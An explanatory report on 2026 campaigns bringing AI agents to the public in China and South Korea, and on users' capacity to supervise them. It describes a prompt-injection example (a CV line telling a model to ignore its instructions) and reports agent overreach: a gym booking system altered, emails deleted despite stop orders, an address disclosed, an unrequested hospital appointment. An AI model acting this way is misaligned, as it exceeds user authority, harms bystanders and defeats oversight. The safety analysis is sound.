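# Do mass onboarding campaigns outpace users' ability to supervise AI agents?

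## What supervising an AI agent requires, and the argument to be tested

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software, such as sending a message or deleting a file. While a chatbot can list the trains to York, an agent with a payment card can also buy the ticket. A mass onboarding campaign is an organised effort to get many people to start using a product quickly, through free access, subsidies, set-up help or compulsion. In 2026 companies and governments began giving agents to the general public in this way, often free and with help to set them up.

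People who use an AI agent also have to supervise it. Supervision covers everything a user does to keep the agent within bounds, from choosing its first settings to checking what it did. The question is whether mass onboarding campaigns bring people in faster than those people learn to supervise agents.

### How an agent works

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that predicts which text should come next. On its own, a model can only write text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are operations in other software, such as reading an inbox, searching a timetable or charging a card. The model writes a request for a tool, and the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to write its next request. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something blocks it. The Australian Signals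 Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, emphasises that these systems pursue loosely specified goals and run without continuous human intervention.

Permissions are the rules about which tools an agent may use, and on what. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines five commercial agents. The Claude chatbot, for example, offers three choices for each permission: always allow, block, or ask for approval. Every such setting has a default that applies until somebody changes it, and newcomers usually keep the default because they don't know they can change it.

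Where an agent runs determines who chooses the defaults and who has to fix them. A self-hosted agent runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, and the user must secure it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, is the main example. A managed agent is run by a company, which sets most of the security settings. The user can make fewer mistakes with those settings but also has less control over them. In ChatGPT's agent mode, for example, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the browser that the agent controls.

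Both kinds are open to prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads overrides its instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the interview, and the model may do so. David C thinks developers may never fully fix this weakness, because a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data and treats both as text to continue. The practical advice is therefore to limit what a hijacked agent could do. He likes the rule that an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power, while it reads, than the stranger has.

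### Booking a train

Suppose a retiree named Doreen has an agent that can access her email, her calendar and a payment card. She asks it to book a train to her sister's for the weekend of the 14th. Supervising the agent on this errand involves five tasks.

Doreen first has to set up the agent. If it is self-hosted, she has to pick the machine it runs on, the account it runs under and the people who can give it orders. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, tells individuals to keep OpenClaw off devices with sensitive data and to avoid running it from an administrator's account. Doreen's only laptop holds everything, and its only account is an administrator's. To follow the advice, she would need a second computer or a rented server, and she would need to know why. With a managed agent, she only has to sign in, connect her accounts and decide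 whether to keep permission prompts, which ask her to allow or refuse an action, or switch on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without them.

Then Doreen grants access. Under the security principle of least privilege, the agent should get only what the task needs. To book the ticket, it needs to see her calendar, spend enough for one fare and perhaps read the confirmation email. It does not need to send or delete mail. Whether Doreen can set those limits depends partly on the other software, since some applications offer only full access or none. Official advice is stricter. In a notice written partly for individuals and families, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told people to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists financial transactions among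 the tasks individuals should not give the open-source version. On that advice, a self-hosted agent should not have her card at all, even for an errand as ordinary as buying a train ticket.

The developer decides how much Doreen has to approve. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the role left to the user, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who can only watch a log and press an emergency off-switch. The same model can run at any of these levels. Doreen is an approver, so the agent works alone and then asks for her approval. Her prompt reads "one adult, single, Saturday 14th, 07:12, £48, non-refundable", and she has to notice that she wanted a return. After forty such prompts she may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

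A prompt also can't help if the agent acts without showing it. The Australian notice relays a news report in which a user asked an agent to book gym classes. The agent altered the booking system to book classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that, and the agent could not undo it. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Doreen's agent might similarly cancel a hospital appointment because it clashed with the cheaper train.

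Someone supervising an agent must be able to stop it, and a typed order may not work. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher, had told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its running text to fit the model's limits, and the condensed version lost the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails. Yue sent three orders to stop from her phone between 6:01 and 6:03, but the deletions continued until she ran to her computer and ended them. A typed "stop" is more text for the model to process, so it can fail like any other instruction. Closing the program or freezing the card at the bank works whatever the model does, but Doreen has to know before something goes wrong that these methods differ from a typed order.

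Last, she checks the agent's work and revokes its access. She looks at the ticket, the card statement, the sent folder and the calendar, not only at the agent's message that all went well. The tools for checking can be poor. IMDA notes that OpenClaw by default keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so if Doreen switches her laptop off at night, she loses the record. Once the errand is over, she takes back the card and the access. Michael and Roesner found that in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, old sessions kept their access to a folder and users could withdraw it only by uninstalling the app.

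### Misconfiguration, over-permissioning and failed oversight

Suppose Doreen's nephew installs the agent and links it to the family group chat so that she can message it from her phone. IMDA warns that OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared channel, so any cousin in the chat could book trains on her card. This is an example of misconfiguration, a set-up that leaves the agent open to outsiders or acting in ways its user did not choose.

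Over-permissioning is giving an agent more access than its tasks need, such as permission to send email in Doreen's name. The extra access may never cause harm, but it can if the agent encounters a prompt injection or misreads a request.

In the third kind of failure, the set-up is sound and the access is narrow, but the prompt shows the wrong date and Doreen presses "allow". This is a failure of oversight, the part of supervision that involves approving, interrupting and reviewing the agent's work while it happens and just after. We should distinguish these kinds of failure because fixing one does not fix the others. For example, a clearer prompt does not stop strangers from instructing an agent.

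Some cases are both misconfiguration and over-permissioning. By default, OpenClaw has the privileges of the account that installs it, so it can open any file Doreen can, including the scan of her passport. This is a misconfiguration because she never chose it, and over-permissioning because booking a train doesn't require it. The six agencies likewise list misconfiguration as one cause of excess access. Anyone counting incidents has to decide whether to count this one once or twice.

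Real incidents can be harder to classify because facts are missing. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) described how Muse, a managed agent from Meta, negotiated a sale on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising that anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted within them. If it acted within them, this looks like over-permissioning, possibly combined with a lapse of oversight. If it overstepped them, the fault lies with the product rather than the user, and better supervision might not have prevented it.

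### What "outpace" can mean

A beginner is a user who has not yet had the practice needed to supervise an agent competently. The claim that adoption outpaces supervision might mean that beginners make up a rising share of users, that the average user suffers more harm than before, or only that total harm is rising. People switch between these meanings, but one quantity can rise while another falls, as the invented figures below show.

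| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 5 million |
| Share who are beginners | 50% | 75% |
| Yearly loss per beginner | £16 | £5 |
| Yearly loss per competent user | £4 | £1 |
| Average loss per user | £10 | £4 |
| Total loss | £10 million | £20 million |

Here the share of beginners rises, harm per user falls by 60%, and total harm doubles. Total harm is the number of users multiplied by the average harm per user, so it rises whenever the number of users grows by a larger factor than the average harm shrinks. A rising total is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with a campaign. Total harm rises with almost any popular product that carries some risk, and the benefits grow with the number of users too.

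The average can also mislead. Suppose the shares of beginners and competent users are those in the table, but the loss per beginner falls only from £16 to £15 and the loss per competent user from £4 to £3. Both groups are safer than before, yet the average loss rises from £10 to £12 because more of the users are now beginners. Evidence on harm per user needs to be split by experience to show whether agents are becoming more dangerous or the share of beginners is growing.

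### The argument

The case that campaigns outpace supervision rests on four premises.

1. Campaigns bring in people sooner, and different people, than would otherwise have come.
2. Safe supervision takes skill that beginners lack.
3. That skill grows more slowly than the number of users.
4. Defaults, automatic checks, helpers and loss limits do not make up the difference.

The first three claims, if true, show only that a growing share of users cannot supervise an AI agent. The fourth is also needed to conclude that harm per user is increasing.

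Premise 1 is about what would have happened without the campaign. It would be doubtful if sign-ups followed the same curve in similar places with and without a campaign, or if the campaign's recruits had much the same age, schooling and computer habits as people who signed up unprompted. It would also weaken if many recruits never connected an email account or a payment card, since an agent with no access needs little supervision.

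The second premise could fail in two ways. If beginners catch the same wrong ticket as often as practised users do, they do not lack the skill. If both groups miss it, waiting for people to gain practice will not help. Some evidence hints at the second possibility. Yue was an expert, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent varies with trust, time and fatigue, none of which experience reliably fixes.

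Premise 3 depends on how fast the number of users grows as well as how fast they learn. Suppose supervision takes six months to learn and nobody quits. If the number of users doubles every three months, three-quarters of them are beginners with less than six months' practice. If it doubles every year, about 29% are beginners. If growth stops, no beginners remain after six months. Evidence that people become competent within weeks would count against the premise, and so would a slowdown in sign-ups. Even if the premise holds, the high share of beginners may be temporary. It would be more worrying if many users never learned to supervise the agent, however long they had it.

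Premise 4 would be undermined by evidence that beginners come to little harm because something other than their own skill protects them. Some protections already exist. AARP, the American organisation for older people, tells its readers that ChatGPT's agent mode asks before making a purchase or sending an email and that they can take over the browser at any time. Automatic checks may also protect users better than their own settings do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that review by a model blocked more overreach than standing rules that participants had written themselves. A £100 cap on Doreen's card limits her loss on it to £100 however carelessly she approves the agent's actions, but it doesn't prevent the agent from deleting email or giving an address to a stranger. The premise could therefore be false for money and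 true for privacy, so the evidence has to cover both.

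## Campaigns in 2026 to bring AI agents to the general public

Large campaigns in China and South Korea tried to get ordinary people using AI agents in 2026, but in very different ways. In March, Chinese companies installed OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, on people's laptops for free. South Korea's government plans to open a free AI service to the whole population on 15 December and to add managed agents to it. Pickle, a small private company, began offering agents to the public two months before that date, without state subsidy.

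### OpenClaw in China

One Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of the internet company Tencent to get OpenClaw on their laptops. According to *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026), the line included students, retirees and office workers, and engineers from Tencent's cloud unit installed the software. People also queued at the Beijing headquarters of the internet company Baidu on 11 March. The Wire China, an online magazine, mentions housewives as well as retirees in the lines at these events.

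They needed the help because OpenClaw is awkward to set up. It has no language model of its own, so users have to choose one from an AI company and connect the agent to their email, calendars and messaging apps. People who couldn't do this and didn't want to queue could pay for help, and Gordon found engineers charging 500 yuan ($72) to install OpenClaw on site. KrASIA's *What is OpenClaw* describes people selling 99-yuan "training camps" at OpenClaw events, where many in the audience seemed more afraid of being left behind than of losing money.

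The set-up was free, but model providers usually charge each time an agent uses their model. The Wire China reported that some users ran up large bills by leaving their agents running in the background. A free installation could therefore bring Tencent a paying customer. Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) links the installation services to higher demand for cloud servers and paid model use.

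Chinese agencies had already warned about OpenClaw's security, but they didn't publish detailed safety guidance for ordinary users until later in the month, after the first installations. Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* reports that the guidance told users to install the agent on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, which is an isolated computer simulated in software. Tencent's engineers had been installing it on laptops that people brought in. Unless those were spare machines, people went home with a set-up that the guidance would soon tell them to avoid. Gordon's account of the day doesn't mention any lesson in limiting or stopping the agent, though an engineer may well have given some advice.

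Some people soon changed their minds. The installers Gordon described also offered to remove OpenClaw for a fee. In *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, Cao and Jiang found that "uninstall OpenClaw" was a trending search on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace. City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* cites analysts who thought anxiety had driven adoption more than practical need had.

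It is unclear how many of March's newcomers still had an agent by the summer. Adverts for removal show that some people wanted their agents removed, but not how many kept them. Installation counts don't show this either. Cao and Jiang quote a security expert who put China's share of the world's OpenClaw-linked systems at 40%, but such a count can include a company's servers as well as a retiree's laptop.

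The products were changing too. In March, Alibaba launched JVS Claw, a phone app for people who can't code, and Baidu launched a cloud version that needs no installation. *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes MuleRun, a more polished agent service that Alibaba launched on 20 May. Someone who deleted OpenClaw in April might therefore have been using a managed agent by June, so a fall in OpenClaw's numbers would not mean that people had given up on agents.

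### Who the Chinese subsidies were for

Local governments in China offered most of their OpenClaw subsidy money to businesses and developers. News reports often mention the subsidies together with the queues, which can give the impression that governments paid ordinary people to use OpenClaw.

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, was the first to act. The district government's draft, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, contains ten measures, and only the first clearly covers ordinary users. Under that measure, the district would encourage companies to open "lobster service zones", named after OpenClaw's red logo, where people could have the agent installed for free. Some of those companies would get a subsidy, but the draft doesn't specify the amount. A second measure would cover 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a ready-to-use storage device, but the draft doesn't specify whether the buyer has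 to be a company.

The other measures are much more generous. Developers who contribute important code or build certain applications could receive up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000). Companies could reclaim up to 40% of what they spend on an agent project, up to 2 million yuan a year each. One-person companies, whose founder is the only shareholder, could get free computing, discounted offices and up to two months' free accommodation. The draft offers the largest sum, 10 million yuan, as an equity investment in return for a stake in the business, although Gordon described it as a grant for one-person companies. Longgang District government's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) also presents the package as a way to attract developers and solo entrepreneurs.

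The high-tech zone in Wuxi, a manufacturing city near Shanghai, took a similar approach. Zhang's *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* lists grants of up to 1 million yuan for local cloud platforms that install OpenClaw for free, and up to 5 million yuan for technical breakthroughs in areas such as robotics.

Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six districts, in cities including Hefei, Hangzhou and Nanjing, that released draft packages within about a week. Changshu's package included training, but for developers. Cheng argues that districts used to compete for companies and jobs and now compete for active agents and the computing they use. If that's right, local officials have a reason to get as many agents running as possible, and much less reason to check who is supervising them.

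It is unclear whether Longgang or Wuxi adopted its draft. Both drafts were open for public comment when Zhang wrote about them, and Longgang's had an "X" in place of the month and day of its start date.

The subsidies probably didn't cause the queue at Tencent, which seems to have formed before Longgang district proposed them. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* dates the event to a Friday, apparently 6 March. Longgang released its draft on 7 March, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026).

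### South Korea's AI for All

In South Korea, the government started the campaign itself. Koh (2026) reported in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* that in July the science ministry announced an AI service built mainly on Korean models and free to everyone, with no limits on use. The ministry wanted to rely less on foreign AI companies and to narrow the digital divide.

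The second aim matters more for supervision. The government estimates that 23 million people, or 44.5% of the population, already use generative AI. Nam (2026) notes in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* that the new service is primarily for people unfamiliar with generative AI. Many of them would first encounter chatbots and agents at about the same time.

Three consortia are building competing versions. The mobile operators SK Telecom and KT each lead one, and Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk, leads the third. Nam (2026) described their plans in September in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*. Kakao's service will be part of KakaoTalk, so users won't have to install an app or learn a new interface. The company aims for 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027.

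SK Telecom is making agents that work by phone call and text message for people who struggle with apps and websites. Choi and Yoon (2026) report in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부* that people will be able to call or text a set phone number without installing anything. The service is aimed particularly at older people, and the company also plans to have the agent call shops and public offices for users.

This would remove most of the work of getting started, but someone would still have to check what the agent does. If Doreen booked her train this way, she would have to notice just from listening that the ticket was a single, not a return.

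Officials want the services to attract many users. At a July briefing covered by Ahn (2026) in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스*, a ministry official suggested that user numbers might decide which services succeed, and that the government should consider replacing a company that attracts very few. He also admitted that the timetable was tight. By December, the government was considering vouchers and "data dividends" to attract users, according to Edaily's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격* (2026).

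The service has not launched yet. According to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026), the ministry confirmed the launch date on 2 December, while the companies were still doing final reviews.

It is less certain how much of the December version will be an agent. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which manages the project, expects to start with general services such as a chatbot and add agents in 2027, including one that books tickets on KTX high-speed trains (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비*). That plan depends on extra funding. On 1 December, though, the science minister told the Cabinet that the services would include agent functions connected to government systems. Both statements could be true if the first agents can do only a few official tasks.

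People who use only a chatbot have no actions to supervise. If Kakao reaches 5 million users in December, many of them may have used only the chatbot, so the total may overstate how many people have an agent to supervise.

Public demand also seems to lean toward search and answers. *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시* (Lee Gu-soon, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults in which 68.5% wanted the service for searching and answering questions, and 38.6% wanted help finding or applying for public services. The survey included no one over 59, so it left out most of the older people the phone service is for.

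Most of the announced protections put duties on the companies. Ahn reported that the companies store users' data and are responsible for it. They can use the data to improve their services if the user consents or if they remove identifying information. The head of the privacy regulator said in September that one-off consent is not enough for agents, and that organisations should keep checking how an agent uses its authority and be able to prove that they do.

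To make it easier for users to get compensation, the ministry also began planning terms of service that require the companies to take reports, investigate them and handle compensation. It did so after a lawmaker complained that people would struggle to prove who had harmed them. Seo (2026), in *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진*, reported that the ministry was also considering letting users see records of what the AI had done. These would help users check an agent's work if they were readable.

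These measures came late, and NIPA's head admitted on 26 November that the agency had not given much weight to problems with agents when it first planned the project. Less than three weeks before launch, the agency was still discussing safeguards with the three consortia. None of the measures described here teaches people to supervise an agent. That may be reasonable for someone who can't use an app, since a company can enforce a sensible limit more reliably than a new user can choose one. But it means a great deal depends on safeguards that the companies and the government have not yet settled.

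### Pickle and the services that blocked it

Pickle grew quickly while the government service was still in testing. A six-person Silicon Valley start-up with Korean founders launched the beta version on 14 October, and it is free in Korea up to a usage limit. According to Moon (2026) in *Why Koreans love viral AI agent Pickle*, the agent logs in to websites for the user through a browser that runs on the company's own remote servers. It also makes phone calls in a synthetic voice that introduces itself as an AI assistant, and users cannot turn this introduction off.

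There are several figures for its growth, and they measure different things:

- Pickle's chief executive said on 1 December that it had attracted about 700,000 users in Korea.
- Nam (2026), in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*, gives more than 400,000 monthly active users just over 40 days after launch.
- IANS's *Controversy surrounding AI agents grows in S. Korea* gives 540,000 downloads in November.
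- Moon cites tracking data showing that daily users rose almost 39-fold between 26 October and 28 November, to 221,000.

Some of the gap between 700,000 and 400,000 may be people who tried Pickle once and left, or the company and the trackers may count differently. The daily figure is more striking because it means usage doubled about every six days for a month, and it suggests that people were coming back. The product is less than eight weeks old, so nobody in the general public has had longer than that to practice with it.

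Reviews give some idea of who these people are. One reviewer had run a Korean medicine clinic for 25 years, and another was a working mother who used Pickle to register a business. IANS quotes a man who has run a workshop for 39 years and now leaves his bookkeeping and schedule to the agent. AI for All hopes to reach non-technical users like these, although the clinic owner had also been paying for ChatGPT Pro and so was hardly new to AI. Moon found that reviewers particularly liked handing over phone calls, but warned that the reviews were neither representative nor verified.

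Meta's Muse, which arranged the Facebook Marketplace sale without its user noticing, is another commercial managed agent. Nam describes Pickle as a similar app fitted to everyday life in Korea. It appeals to people partly because it does things they already wanted someone else to do, such as calling the tax office or booking a restaurant, so they did not need a government to persuade them to use it.

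Korean companies soon began blocking Pickle. The rail operator KORAIL did so in November. KTX tickets are hard to get, and KORAIL argued that automated booking was unfair to other customers and could strain its system. Nam (2026) reported in *State-backed AI agents' access to rail booking raises fair competition concerns* that KORAIL also objected to agents using customers' account details to operate its website without KORAIL's approval.

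The three mobile operators refuse customer-service calls from agents. They can't easily tell whether an agent represents the customer or how much authority the customer gave it, and it is unclear who would be liable for a mistake. Naver, Korea's main search company, cut off account links on 2 December, citing stability and user protection. The online retailer Coupang will admit only agents it has approved in advance, and the fashion shop Musinsa has blocked them, partly to stop them from buying up limited editions. *피클, 가입자 본인 확인과 권한 위임 범위 파악 어려워* (Seo, 2026) reports these details and adds that Pickle's link to KakaoTalk messages is also suspended, though Kakao did not block it.

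Some of these worries are well founded. Lee Na-yeon mentions reports that Pickle phoned a hospital to make an appointment nobody had asked for and inferred private information about a user's family from connected data. The first is plainly overreach. Also, if an agent calls to cancel a customer's phone contract, the person answering has no good way of knowing whether the customer wants that.

But several of the companies also stand to lose from outside agents. Naver and Kakao have announced their own agents. Hyun (2026), in *AI 에이전트에 흔들리는 플랫폼 생태계*, reports that they fear losing contact with their users, and access to data, as outside agents such as Pickle and Muse come between them. SK Telecom and KT turn away other companies' agents while building their own for AI for All. KORAIL has agreed to let the three government-backed consortia book tickets through an official software connection,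 which it says meets its security standards and makes clear who is responsible. That is an advantage, but a start-up official quoted by Nam asked whether small companies would get the same access.

Whatever the motives, the blocks limit what an agent can do for a beginner. If Pickle is blocked from buying KTX tickets, it can't buy the wrong one. But careful users lose the same function, and the blocks don't affect accounts that remain connected.

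### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Type of agent | What was free | Who it was for | Safety training | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation events, China, from March | Self-hosted (OpenClaw) | Installation | Anyone who turned up with a laptop | None mentioned; official guidance came later | Nearly 1,000 people at Tencent in one afternoon |
| Draft subsidies, Longgang and Wuxi | Mostly OpenClaw | Installation for the public; computing and office space for some businesses | Mainly companies, developers and one-person companies | None in Longgang's draft | Unclear whether either district adopted its draft |
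| AI for All, South Korea | Managed, with a chatbot first | Basic service, without usage limits | Everyone, especially people new to AI | None in the plans described | Launch due 15 December; Kakao wants 5 million monthly users that month |
| Pickle, South Korea, from October | Managed | Use up to a limit | Anyone who wants errands done | None mentioned | About 700,000 users in seven weeks |

None of these campaigns made people take a course first, as some programmes do.

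Premise 1 was that campaigns bring people in sooner than they would otherwise have come, and also bring in different people. The evidence that free access speeds adoption is fairly good, but the case for crediting governments is weak. Tencent drew its crowd before Longgang offered any money, and Pickle grew extremely fast without state subsidy. Pickle is also running a campaign, because it gives its product away at a company's expense, so it doesn't show what happens without one. A better comparison would be an equally good agent that charged everyone from the first day.

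Kakao's target suggests that a campaign can reach many more people when it starts from an app they already have. A launch on 15 December leaves 17 days of the month, so to meet the target Kakao would need to attract about seven times as many users as Pickle has, in roughly a third of the time. Kakao may not manage that, but no start-up could attempt it.

The installation events give the clearest hint of whether campaigns bring in different people. Anyone who could easily install OpenClaw had little reason to queue, so the events must have drawn mostly people who found it difficult. Tencent's engineers solved an installation problem that had kept many beginners from using the agent, but this did not make the beginners better at supervising it. Some of them would otherwise have paid an installer 500 yuan, and a head count can't separate them from the retirees who would never have installed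 it without the events. The thousand people who came are also a tiny share of China's population.

In Korea, commercial appeal alone would probably have drawn many of the people who are comfortable with apps to AI agents, including some who are neither young nor technical. It seems much less likely to have drawn people who can't use an app at all. SK Telecom's phone service is still only planned and has no users. If it works, it could be the best example of a campaign reaching people the market had missed, but those people would also be among the least prepared to supervise an agent.

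The first figures from AI for All will be easy to misread. SK Telecom is turning its existing AI service, which has more than 10 million monthly users, into its new one, so it could report a large audience on the first day without having reached anyone new. More useful figures would be how many users are over 60, how many had never used a chatbot, and how many have let the service book, pay for or apply for something on their behalf.

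## What diffusion research says about fast and subsidised adoption

Diffusion research is the study of how new products and practices spread through a population. Many early studies followed American farmers deciding whether to try a new seed or weed spray, and later ones covered medicines, contraceptives and consumer goods. The field offers evidence on whether campaigns change who adopts a product, and a way to calculate what share of users will be beginners at a given growth rate.

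### Early and late adopters

The best-known theory in the field comes from Everett Rogers, an American communication scholar. His *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983) groups people by how early they adopt something relative to other eventual adopters. If the number of new adopters in each period forms a bell curve, Rogers divides the curve at fixed distances from the average adoption date. The last column below gives figures he cites on how often Ohio farmers gave up innovations they had adopted.

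| Category | Share of adopters | Rogers's one-word description | Gave up the innovation (Ohio farmers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | Venturesome | 14% (with early adopters) |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | Respectable | 14% (with innovators) |
| Early majority | 34% | Deliberate | 27% |
| Late majority | 34% | Skeptical | 34% |
| Laggards | 16% | Traditional | 40% |

Rogers set the shares in the second column by choosing where to cut the curve, but the differences between the groups are research findings. Earlier adopters tend to have more schooling, more money and higher social status, and they cope better with uncertainty. Age is a poor predictor of early adoption. About half of 228 studies found no link, 19% found that earlier adopters were younger, and 33% found that they were older. We can therefore infer little from Doreen's retirement about when she would have got an agent.

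Rogers thinks late adopters give up on innovations more often partly because they misuse ones that could have worked for them, and partly because they have less money to absorb a failure. He doesn't think they are foolish to wait. In 1954 he interviewed an Iowa farmer who said he refused all the new farm chemicals because they killed earthworms and songbirds. Rogers classed him as a laggard, but decided he had been far ahead of his time after American regulators banned DDT and several other farm chemicals. Someone who turns down a free AI agent in 2026 may also have judged the risk well.

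### Learning that a product exists and learning to use it

Rogers divides the decision to adopt into five stages. Doreen learns that agents exist and roughly what they do (knowledge), comes to like the idea (persuasion), chooses to get one (decision), starts using it (implementation), and then looks for reassurance that she chose well, or stops using it (confirmation).

These stages used to take a long time. None of the 148 Iowa farmers in one study adopted either of two innovations as soon as they heard of it, and 73% of those who adopted a new weed spray decided to use it in a later year than they heard about it. In a field experiment, free trials of a weed spray shortened the process by about a year. Farmers who waited could watch their neighbours' fields, but a person who installs an agent in the week she first hears of one has no neighbours who have already used one for a season.

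Group pressure can also change the order of the stages. Rogers describes a meeting in a Korean village where a government official lectured married women about the intrauterine device and then asked for a show of hands. Eighteen women volunteered and went straight to a clinic, so they decided before they had really formed an opinion. The OpenClaw queues were much less coercive, but if analysts were right that anxiety drove people more than practical need did, some people in the queues may also have decided before they had really formed an opinion.

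Rogers also separates three kinds of knowledge:

- *Awareness-knowledge* is knowing that something exists. Doreen has it once she hears that an agent can book trains.
- *How-to knowledge* is knowing how to use it properly, such as where to find the permission settings and how to take back the card.
- *Principles knowledge* is knowing why it works. For an agent, that includes why a typed "stop" can fail and why a stranger's email can redirect it.

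People can adopt something without principles knowledge (an understanding of how it works), but Rogers thinks they are then more likely to misuse it. Some farmers in Colombia, for example, damaged their seed potatoes by putting chemical fertiliser directly on top of them, as they had always done with cattle manure. They applied a sensible old habit to a product that worked differently. People used to chatbots could make a similar mistake with agents, since a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it.

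In Rogers's experience, people who promote innovations spend most of their effort on raising awareness, which advertising could often do more cheaply. He thought they would be more useful teaching people how to use the product. The 2026 campaigns also installed agents or put them in familiar apps, but their published descriptions don't mention teaching users to supervise them. Rogers also found that few researchers had studied this how-to knowledge, so his theory is much better evidence about when people adopt a product than about how well they use it.

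### Why supervision may spread more slowly than agents

An agent and the habits needed to supervise it can be thought of as two separate innovations. Doreen benefits from the agent on the day it books her ticket. Supervising it benefits her by preventing problems, and she may never know that they would have happened.

Rogers uses the term *preventive innovations* for things people adopt to avoid a possible future harm. His examples include seat belts, insurance and contraceptives. Such innovations tend to spread slowly, even among people who can easily get them and agree that they need them. If checking an agent's work is similar, the number of agent users could grow quickly while the habit of checking spreads slowly. This supports premise 3, but only by analogy, and it gives no estimate of how large the gap would be.

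A scare sometimes leads people to adopt a precaution sooner. Rogers notes that many women start using contraception after a pregnancy scare, which he calls a *cue-to-action*. Losing £48 on a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day might have the same effect on Doreen. A leaked passport scan might too, but it would do her more harm. Developers can also reduce the problem by building the precaution into the product, because nobody has to adopt a spending cap that is already on.

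Adopting only part of a package can be worse than adopting none of it. Rogers cites a study of 107 Mississippi farmers and three ways of growing more corn: fertiliser, hybrid seed and denser planting. Farmers who only planted more densely harvested less than if they had changed nothing, and 8% of the farmers used combinations that didn't work. Giving an agent access to everything without permission prompts is also adopting only part of a package. A campaign that delivers the agent in one afternoon and leaves the precautions for later would put many users in this position, at least for a while.

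### What incentives do

For Rogers, an incentive is a payment in cash or in kind that encourages people to change what they do. The payment can go to the adopter or to somebody who persuades adopters, which he calls a *diffuser incentive*. He draws these conclusions, mainly from family-planning programmes:

- Incentives speed up adoption. They make the product more attractive, and they can prompt people who already like the idea to act on it.
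- They bring in different people. The first adopters are usually better off than average, but when programmes paid large sums for accepting family planning, the poorest people seemed to adopt first.
- They increase the number of adopters, but "the quality of such adoption decisions may be relatively low". People who adopt partly to get the payment have less motivation to continue afterwards, so the programme may achieve less than it intended.

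The last of these is the most worrying for AI agents but also the most tentative. A poor family that accepts money for contraception may badly need the money. Free access to an agent comes with no separate reward, so people have little reason to accept it unless they expect to use the agent or are afraid of missing out. The vouchers and "data dividends" that South Korea's government has considered would be much closer to what Rogers studied, because people could sign up for the reward.

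Rogers's main concern about "low quality" adoption was that people would stop using the innovation. If Doreen loses interest in a free agent and disconnects her accounts, the campaign has wasted some money, but she is no worse off. "Low quality" can also mean that she keeps using the agent without ever deciding what it should be allowed to do, which would be worse.

Longgang's draft subsidy for companies that install OpenClaw for the public is a diffuser incentive. Its effect on quality depends on what the district pays for. If it pays per installation, an engineer who spends half an hour explaining permissions earns the company less than one who uses that time to install three more agents. The district could instead pay for each user who can show, a month after installation, that they know how to stop the agent.

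Rogers also described *overadoption*, which is adoption that experts think should not have happened, and he thought preventing it was part of a promoter's job. His main example is the CAT scanner, which uses a computer to build detailed X-ray images. The number in the United States rose from 6 in 1973 to 1,471 in 1980, before anyone had formally proved that the scanners were safe and effective. Yet in 1981 some city hospitals that could have used one had none. By this definition, anyone who lets a self-hosted agent handle payments against official advice is overadopting, even though someone who runs the same agent on a spare laptop might not be.

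### The Bass model

Rogers's theory describes who adopts and why, but it doesn't give a growth rate. Marketing researchers usually calculate one with a model that Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Bass assumed that when a person first buys a product depends on how many people have already bought it, and he tested this assumption against sales data for eleven consumer durables. The model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well.

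If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, the model is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

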